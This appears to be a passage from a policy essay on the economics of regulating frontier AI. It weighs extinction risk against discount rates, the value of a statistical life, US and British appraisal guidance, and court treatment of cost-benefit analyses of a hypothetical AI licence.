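Jones and Shulman and Thornley value lives in much the same way, so most of the gap between them comes from how much they expect spending to reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to reduce it by 0.1 percentage points. Jones expects a year of US output, about $29 trillion, to reduce it by 0.25 percentage points, which is roughly 1/29 as much per dollar. Cheap measures such as safety testing may well be closer to Shulman and Thornley's case, and restructuring the whole industry closer to Jones's.

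### How much risk faster growth could justify

A rule that slows AI also delays any benefits AI would bring. Growiec and Prettner compare a world without an AI takeover, where the economy grows at 1.75% a year, with one where AI runs the economy and either kills everyone at once or makes growth much faster. They calculate the highest probability of extinction that a planner would accept. The table gives their results for growth of 30% a year.

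| μ | Discount rate 1% | Discount rate 3% | Discount rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

The result here depends heavily on μ and very little on the discount rate. With μ at 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so decades of very fast growth are worth a large gamble. With μ above 1, well-being has a ceiling, so people already close to it would gain little from getting richer but would still lose everything if humanity went extinct. The difference between HM Treasury's μ of 1 and Freeman and Groom's 1.25 matters little when discounting a railway, but in this decision even a small increase above 1 can completely change the answer.

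The figures for μ above 1 depend on how close people's well-being already is to its ceiling. Growiec and Prettner set well-being to zero at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. If the multiple were 50, the tolerable risk with a μ of 1.5 and a 3% discount rate would be about 9%, not 0.28%. Their finding that almost no risk is acceptable is therefore much less robust than it appears from the table.

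The discount rate matters again if extinction comes late. With μ at 1.5, a planner who discounts at 3% would accept rapid growth followed by certain extinction only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. The minimum delay is 118 years at a discount rate of 5% and 3,567 years at 0.2%.

Longer lives affect the cost-benefit balance more than greater wealth does. In slides from July 2025, Jones summarises an earlier paper, "The AI Dilemma", in which AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a one-off risk of killing everyone. With a μ of 1, people would accept a risk of 33%, while more risk-averse people would accept 2% or less. If AI also halved mortality, even the more risk-averse people would accept about 25%. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, so the ceiling no longer limits the gains.

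These limits apply to a choice between risky AI and no AI. *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024), which summarises and extends Jones's paper for non-economists, adds economic growth from other sources and the option of pausing to work on safety. Both weaken the case for accepting a high risk, because people who wait can still get richer and may get the same AI later at lower risk. A licence leaves open the option of pausing, so someone who would accept a 25% risk rather than give up AI forever may still want the licence.

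### What waiting costs

Even a short wait for superintelligence may lead to deaths that it could have prevented. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and about 21 million people would die in that time. If superintelligence would have prevented all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, the wait must lower the probability of extinction by about 0.27 percentage points to save as many lives as are lost. This is roughly 130 times the reduction needed for a $100 billion rule to break even. For someone who gives superintelligence only a 10% chance of bringing such cures quickly, the wait would need to lower the probability of extinction by only 0.027 points.

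A person with Ada's p of 10% can easily believe that waiting would cut the danger by 0.27 percentage points, because that is less than 3% of it. Someone with the superforecasters' p of 0.38% would have to believe that waiting would remove about 70% of the danger.

Delaying growth also has a cost. If full automation raised growth from 1.75% to 30%, a 126-day delay would lower output by about 9% at every later date. In today's US economy, that would be about $2.6 trillion a year. A licence with direct costs of $100 billion is therefore cheap only for people who don't expect AI to transform the economy soon, and many of them also think the danger is small.

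On Bostrom's assumptions about longer lives, a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people now alive and save the rest would raise the average life expectancy of everyone now alive. Few would accept such a launch, but an analyst who adds up life-years needs a further principle to rule it out. The same principle might also rule out a launch with a 96% chance of killing everyone.

Some safety measures need not delay anything. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing power between building stronger models, safety research and serving customers. At full speed, the most advanced stage of development takes 18 months. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received in that time, about two months' worth, the extra safety research lowers the probability of losing control of AI from 75% to 51%. If the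 probability at full speed is instead 25%, it falls to 14%. Every new capability, including any that leads to a cure, still arrives on its original date.

Each percentage point of safety costs customers about twice as much in the second case as in the first, so p affects the price of safety as well as its value. Gan presents the numbers as a scenario built on risk judgements, not as a forecast. They also depend on the assumption that extra computing power produces safety knowledge that works, which a sceptic would doubt.

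### Rules that may not lower the risk

So far the rule has always reduced the risk. Suppose instead that a licence has a 20% chance of halving the risk, a 10% chance of raising it by a quarter because work moves to a less careful developer, and a 70% chance of doing nothing. On average it removes 7.5% of the risk. At a cost of $100 billion and a 3% discount rate, the licence is worthwhile if p is above about 0.04%, so even a fairly unworried person might support it.

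But if the licence has a 40% chance of backfiring, its expected gains and losses cancel, and no value of p can justify the cost. If backfiring is more likely than that, a higher p makes the licence worse. People who are very worried about AI therefore have the most reason to study how a rule would work before they vote for it.

Theory gives little general guidance on whether a rule will make AI safer or more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental work. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also makes AGI more dangerous on arrival depends on which side of a critical size the market falls, so a cap on computing power could make AGI safer in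 one market and more dangerous in another. Above that size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A regulator therefore can't take a company's willingness to proceed as evidence that the benefits exceed the risks.

A sceptic can also question the danger itself. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) observes that studies like Jones's assume a superintelligence with the wrong goals will harm people. In a break-even calculation, doubting this assumption lowers p, so someone who thinks harm half as likely needs a rule twice as effective.

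### Prices taken from small risks

Estimates of the value of a statistical life come from small risks of death, often around 1 in 10,000, such as those of dangerous jobs. Nobody has observed what people would pay to avoid a 10% chance of death. At $14.2 million a life, avoiding that risk would be worth $1.42 million per person, about 17 years of US output per head. The $180 trillion in the first table exceeds six years of national output. Such figures show that the benefit is very large, but no population could pay them.

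Income limits willingness to pay because each further sacrifice hurts more than the last. Jones's rough formula ignores this effect and gives a recommended spending level of 40% of output in the main case. Solving the same model exactly gives 15.8%, before any correction for the years of cost.

The objection barely weakens the break-even calculation, in which each person pays about $294 to remove a risk of 1 in 48,000, a smaller risk than those economists study. The method is reliable for deciding whether a $100 billion rule is worth its cost, but not for deciding whether a country should give up a third of its income.

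It is harder to say whether extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths. A person who risks death at work expects family, friends and country to survive. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than of humanity's, because extinction would leave no children to outlive them. If so, official values are too low for this purpose. No one knows by how much, and asking people would probably not settle it, since the share who thought extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 77% in the survey.

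*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) more broadly questions whether cost-benefit analysis suits highly uncertain, safety-critical decisions or harms that nobody can quantify. A break-even figure partly addresses this concern because it doesn't require an estimate of p. But it still requires a cost estimate, and a shift of power from citizens to a few companies has no obvious price, whether counted as a cost or a benefit.

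### Fat tails

In 2009 Weitzman proved what he called a dismal theorem, that if the probability of disasters falls slowly enough as they get worse (a "fat tail"), the expected value of a little more future consumption can be infinite. A society that took this literally would give up almost anything to insure itself against disaster.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that there is a 1% chance that a disaster halves consumption, and that each further halving is a third as likely as the one before. With μ at 2, each halving makes an extra pound four times as valuable. Each step then adds four-thirds as much to the expected value of a pound as the previous one, so the total has no limit. If each further halving were only a fifth as likely, each step would add less than the last, and together they would add only about 0.2 to a value that is 1 today. An analyst could not work out which ratio was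 right from data on ordinary years, however much data there was.

The usual reply is that consumption can't keep halving, because at some point people die. The value of a statistical life puts a finite price on those deaths, which makes extinction easier to handle than extreme poverty. But the answer then depends on how many halvings the analyst counts. In the case with no limit, stopping after five halvings adds 0.4 to the value of a pound and stopping after ten adds 2.0.

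Gains can also be infinite. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner with a μ of 0.7 and a 3% discount rate assigns infinite value to 30% growth, and so would accept any chance of extinction short of certainty. An analyst who treats an unlimited loss as decisive for a licence has no good reason to object when an opponent treats an unlimited gain as decisive against it. It seems better to cap both and report how much the result depends on the caps.

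### Several catastrophes at once

Governments could also spend money on dangers other than AI. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that a society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe whose prevention, taken alone, is worth more than it costs. Each project leaves people poorer, so paying for the next one is a greater sacrifice. A licence at $294 a head would barely affect what the country could afford to do about pandemics, but a plan to spend a tenth of output on AI would.

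The value of reducing AI risk also depends on other extinction risks. Suppose AI and a pandemic each have a 50% chance of ending humanity, independently. Removing only the AI risk raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%. If the pandemic risk has already been eliminated, removing the AI risk raises it from 50% to 100%, twice as large a gain. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes a related effect, in which people who acknowledge a risk of extinction discount the future more and so have less incentive to prevent extinction. Governments should therefore evaluate protection against AI and against pandemics together, since either may look like poor value while the other danger remains.

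Measures against the same danger make each other less valuable. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape ends in existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability and reduce the total risk by half a percentage point. Early detection would halve the second, which would also remove half a point on its own, but only a quarter of a point if the laboratories were already safer. Similarly, if developers' own testing already halves the risk from AI, a licence that halves the remaining risk removes only a quarter of the original risk. The original probability of catastrophe, p, must then be twice as high for a $100 billion rule to break even.

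## The official rules for discounting and how they would treat a frontier AI regulation

An agency weighing the costs and benefits of a licence for frontier AI could not choose its own discount rate. In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rates for regulatory analysis, and in Britain HM Treasury does. American officials have mostly taken their rates from financial markets, while British officials choose values for δ, μ and g with advice from academic economists.

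### The American rates

Under Circular A-4, OMB's 2003 manual for regulatory analysis, agencies report a rule's value at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate approximates the real return on long-term government debt and represents the rate at which savers trade present consumption for future consumption. The 7% rate approximates the pre-tax return on private capital, which is what the money might have earned elsewhere. If a rule has important effects on later generations, an agency may add a calculation at a lower but positive rate.

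In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced the two rates with a single rate of 2%. The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) explains that the rate would change automatically with a moving average of yields on ten-year government bonds. The draft rate had been 1.7%, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, and over 50 years that difference changes a present value by 16%. The rate declined for very distant effects. An account of the revision on the American Economic Association's website gives 2.0% for effects up to 2079, falling to 1.1% for effects between 2164 and 2172.

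The new circular lasted less than 15 months. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB, in Executive Order 14192, to revoke it and bring back the 2003 text. OMB does not seem to have issued a replacement. In March 2026 it published new discount rates (OMB 2026), but these apply to decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building, not to regulatory analysis.

Economists have also argued about the role of peer review. OMB invited eight outside reviewers, including Cordes, to comment on the 2023 draft. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (Cordes, 2026) summarises their advice on discount rates, uncertainty and unquantified effects, and its subtitle refers to "an ignored consensus", a complaint about how OMB handled the advice. A marked-up comparison of the two texts (OMB, 2023) shows that the 2003 circular also had outside reviewers.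 But the president restored that circular eleven days after taking office, too soon for anyone to have reviewed whether rates chosen two decades earlier still fitted the evidence.

### Britain's new rate

HM Treasury had used a discount rate of 3.5% since 2003, according to the York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*. The Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* still gave that figure for short-term proposals in February 2026. In June, Mark Freeman and Ben Groom delivered a review that proposed two new schedules.

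| Years from now | Old schedule | Proposed, standard projects | Proposed, social insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Later | 2.0%, falling to 1.0% | Explicit welfare analysis | Explicit welfare analysis |

To reach 3%, Freeman and Groom start with a δ of 0.5%, a μ of 1.25 and growth of 1.5%. They subtract half a percentage point because people who fear a severe slump save more, which lowers the return on safe investments. The result is 1.875%, which they round up to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, their survey and other countries' guidance. They then add one percentage point for risk, which replaces HM Treasury's old allowance for catastrophes. They justify this addition by arguing that most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is already doing well and people need them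 least.

Freeman and Groom define social insurance projects as measures, such as pandemic preparedness, that address severe risks to the whole of society and bring the most benefit when the economy is in acute decline. For these projects, they subtract half a point instead of adding the extra point, which halves the short-term rate.

Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) reports that HM Treasury said on 4 September it would lower the main rate. The chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the cut to 3% in the Budget. The University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and that one of the changes is a review of the rate every five years. These totals don't show whether the social insurance rate is now in force, or whether departments must stop testing their results at other rates,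 as Freeman and Groom advised. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013, updated 2026) has reflected the new approach since 28 October. Departments should use it to appraise regulations as well as spending, so it would cover an AI licence.

The European Commission's guidance for impact assessments recommends a real discount rate of 3%. The guidance would have been of little help with frontier AI, because the Commission published its assessment of the AI Act in 2021, before the European Parliament and the member states added the rules on general-purpose models during negotiations.

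### One licence under six schedules

Suppose a licence costs $100 billion today and lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills all 340 million Americans from 0.02% to 0.01%. At $14.2 million a life, the expected benefit is $483 billion before discounting. The table shows the present value of that benefit if the danger is 10 or 50 years away. The last column shows the starting risk, p, at which a licence that halved the risk would just break even if the danger is 50 years away.

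| Schedule | Danger in 10 years | Danger in 50 years | Break-even p, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 circular, 7% | $245 billion | $16 billion | 0.122% |
| US, 2003 circular, 3%; also the EU | $359 billion | $110 billion | 0.018% |
| US, 2023 circular, 2% | $396 billion | $179 billion | 0.011% |
| Britain, old schedule | $342 billion | $95 billion | 0.021% |
| Britain, proposed standard schedule | $359 billion | $121 billion | 0.016% |
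| Britain, proposed social insurance schedule | $416 billion | $253 billion | 0.008% |

If the danger is ten years away, the licence passes the cost-benefit test under all of these rules. If it is 50 years away, the licence fails under Britain's old schedule and passes under the proposed one, even though the evidence about AI is the same. In the United States, the licence at that distance passes at 3% and fails at 7%. An agency has to report both results, and Circular A-4 has no formula for choosing between them, so the officials and politicians who read the analysis have to decide.

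These figures assume that the money value of a life stays constant, but neither country treats it that way. American agencies raise it as incomes grow. Under the guidance that Freeman and Groom reviewed, British departments discounted health effects at 1.5% instead of 3.5%, because health does not lose its value as people get richer. At a constant 1.5%, the benefit in 50 years is worth $229 billion, so the licence could have been approved under Britain's old rules. Freeman and Groom would drop the separate rate, convert health effects into money each year, and let the value placed on health rise by perhaps 2% a year. Under the proposed standard schedule, the licence's benefit would then be worth $327 billion.

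The same adjustment gives a strange result with the social insurance schedule. The price of a life would rise faster than the discount rate, so the benefit would be worth $681 billion today, well above the $483 billion it would be worth if the danger were immediate. The two adjustments conflict because the low discount rate is for benefits that reach people in a slump, while the rising price of life assumes that people have become richer. Before using either, an analyst should have to say whether the licence is meant for a slump or for a richer future.

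### Whether a licence is insurance

Freeman and Groom's examples of social insurance include counter-terrorism measures that avert the largest attacks, so a policy can qualify by preventing a disaster as well as by reducing its effects. A department could argue that an AI licence qualifies because it prevents a disaster, and it would have a strong motive to do so because the lower schedule doubles the licence's value in the table. Freeman and Groom would allow the lower rate only with HM Treasury's explicit consent.

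The argument is sound for some AI policies. With μ at 1.25, an extra pound does about 2.4 times as much good for people whose consumption has halved. A programme to restore power and payments after an AI-driven attack would benefit people in that position.

But AI could also cause damage during a boom. Expert forecasters surveyed in 2026 put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 five times higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress, and rapid progress would also make people rich. If consumption had risen tenfold, saving a pound's worth of property would do only about an eighteenth as much good as it does today. A rule that mainly prevented financial losses in such a world should have a higher discount rate than an ordinary project. Extinction fits neither description, because it would leave no survivors to benefit from an extra pound.

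### Whether a licence is transformational

Freeman and Groom would give up the standard schedule for what they call transformational projects, which are large and complex and may change the economy's growth rate. Analysts would instead work out the effects on welfare directly. IFoA's *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), in which a group of British actuaries comments on the review, counts technological innovation among the policy challenges that involve transformational change.

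Whether a waiting period for frontier AI is transformational depends on what someone expects from the technology. If full automation would make the economy grow far faster, even the estimated four-month delay from a 60-day wait would leave output noticeably lower at every later date, and no standard discount rate would be appropriate. Someone who expects AI to resemble earlier software would see the same wait as a modest burden on a few companies. An official who chooses a method is therefore also making a judgment about how powerful AI will be.

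A direct welfare analysis would model survival year by year instead of including extinction risk in the discount rate. The analyst would still have to choose a hazard rate, a rate of pure time preference (δ), an elasticity of marginal utility (μ) and a way to count people not yet born. The method would make disagreements about these choices visible but would not settle them.

Freeman and Groom prefer to assess irreversible effects with a method called real options, which puts a value on keeping a choice open. Suppose a model is worth 100 if it is safe and −400 if it is dangerous, and there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. Releasing it now has an expected value of 90 − 40 = 50, so release is better than a permanent ban. But suppose a year of testing costs 5 and would reliably identify a dangerous model. The developer would then release only a safe one, and at a 3% discount rate the plan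 to test first is worth 90/1.03 − 5, or about 82. Testing would be better than immediate release even if it caught only one dangerous model in five. A regulator choosing only between approval and a ban would miss the value of testing first.

### Where the probability would come from

No official body in either country publishes a probability of AI catastrophe that agencies must use. Britain's National Risk Register estimates the likelihood of sudden emergencies over the next few years, but the government has classed AI as a long-running "chronic" risk, which gets no such estimate.

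An American agency would have to produce its own estimate of the risk. For rules with effects of at least $1 billion a year, the 2003 circular requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty. It allows agencies to use expert judgement, for example from a Delphi exercise, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see one another's answers and revise their own. The agency picks the experts and doesn't have to include superforecasters or members of the public. Economists at OMB then review its work. If the science is too uncertain for probabilities, the agency may present several scenarios without saying how likely each is.

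An agency should describe benefits that it cannot quantify at all and, where possible, calculate how large they would have to be to justify the rule's cost. British guidance leaves more to judgement. London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* explains that value-for-money decisions should weigh unpriced effects, risk and uncertainty alongside the monetary total. A minister could therefore follow the guidance while approving a licence with a negative total or refusing one with a positive total.

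### What courts would accept

American courts don't enforce Circular A-4 or the executive orders behind it, but they can strike down a rule as arbitrary. If an agency relies on a cost-benefit analysis, a serious flaw in that analysis can be grounds for doing so. Four cases suggest how judges might treat an estimate of p.

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court overturned most of a ban on asbestos. The Environmental Protection Agency had counted the lives the ban would save over 13 years and treated lives saved later as unquantified benefits. The court held that such benefits can decide a close case but cannot justify a rule whose measured costs far exceed its measured benefits. An agency regulating AI would be open to the same objection if it measured costs carefully but listed survival as an unquantified benefit.

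An agency also takes a legal risk if it leaves the benefit out. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA*, a 2007 case about fuel economy, another appeals court held that officials could not value cuts in carbon emissions at zero just because estimates of their value varied widely. The same reasoning would apply to an agency that ignored AI catastrophe because forecasters disagree about it.

Judges defer more to an agency's estimate of p. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court let nuclear regulators assume that buried waste would release no radiation, reasoning that courts should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. That deference would protect an agency's estimate whether it was 5% or close to zero.

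In 2016 the Transportation Security Administration also defended its rule on airport body scanners partly with a break-even analysis, which calculated how often the scanners would have to stop an attack for their benefits to equal their costs. An appeals court upheld the rule in 2017, although the challengers had focused on whether scanners would lead more travellers to drive, which is more dangerous than flying.

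An agency also needs the legal power to act. The Supreme Court now expects clear authorisation from Congress for rules of great economic and political significance, and a rule requiring a licence for frontier AI would probably be one. Congress could require the licence itself without a cost-benefit analysis, and the agency would then have to justify only the details left to it.

### Whether cost-benefit review could block a licence

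No federal licence for frontier models has gone through this process, so the evidence comes from other fields. The law professor John Coates studied financial regulations, which also aim to prevent rare and very costly crises. He concluded that their costs and benefits could not feasibly be quantified with precision and reliability, and that attempts to do so amounted to guesswork. No AI licence could satisfy a court that demanded such precision.

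In 2016 the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner argued instead that regulators who lack data should still put their best guess into numbers, so that other people can criticise it and later agencies can improve it. That advice suits AI better, because if an agency declines to estimate p, readers may treat it as zero.

Cheap rules should pass a review of this kind. A licence that costs $100 billion and halves a danger 50 years away would pass even at the 7% rate if p is at least 0.122%, which is below the superforecasters' 2022 median for extinction. An expensive delay, or a licence that removes only a small share of the risk, could fail.

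Executive Order 14192 may be a greater obstacle to frontier AI regulation than the discount rate. It requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one, and it limits the total cost of new regulations without counting their benefits. A licensing rule with benefits fifty times its cost would therefore use up as much of that limit as an equally costly rule with no benefits. The order exempts rules that concern national security, which gives the government a reason to present AI regulation as a security measure.

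That is roughly what happened in 2026. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government early access to their strongest models. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which returned to the market on 1 July. No cost-benefit analysis of either measure appears to be public. Congress has exempted export controls from the usual public comment requirements and from most judicial review, so the government did not have to publish its p, its discount rate or its cost estimate.

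### Showing the disagreement

An agency that does publish its analysis can present the same evidence in several ways. Suppose a $100 billion licence removes only 1% of the risk of losing the whole population 50 years from now. The table gives the licence's value, in billions of dollars, for three beliefs about p. The first two are the median forecasts of extinction from superforecasters and AI experts in 2022, and the third is Ada's.

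| p without the licence | US, 7% | US, 3% | Britain, proposed standard | Britain, proposed social insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 6 | 42 | 46 | 96 |
| 3% | 49 | 330 | 364 | 759 |
| 10% | 164 | 1,101 | 1,214 | 2,531 |

The licence fails on the superforecasters' belief and passes on Ada's at every discount rate. The rate changes the result only for someone who agrees with the AI experts and would consider 7%. An agency that averaged the first two beliefs and used 3% would report a value of $186 billion, hiding the one disagreement that determines whether the licence passes.

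Freeman and Groom object to testing several rates because they think official guidance should express a single view of social welfare. This is a fair objection to letting departments choose whichever δ suits them. It is a weaker objection to showing different beliefs about p, because a ministry cannot settle a question of fact by adopting a policy on it.

A break-even probability is shorter to report. For this licence it is 0.9% at a discount rate of 3% and 6.1% at 7%, and the agency does not have to commit to its own estimate of the risk. But someone still has to judge whether the real risk is above the break-even figure, and an official can do so without giving reasons. Printing the estimates of named panels beside that figure would make it harder to leave the reasons out.

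Neither method shows how much of the benefit goes to people not yet born, but Winter and colleagues' proposal to report future generations as a separate group would. In the earlier example, with δ at 0.5%, a policy that prevents certain extinction in ten years is worth 26.5 years of present well-being to people now alive and another 163.5 years to everyone born later. A legislator who thinks the government has no duty to create future people can ignore the second figure and still use the first. If the agency published only the total of 190, that legislator might reasonably distrust the whole analysis.
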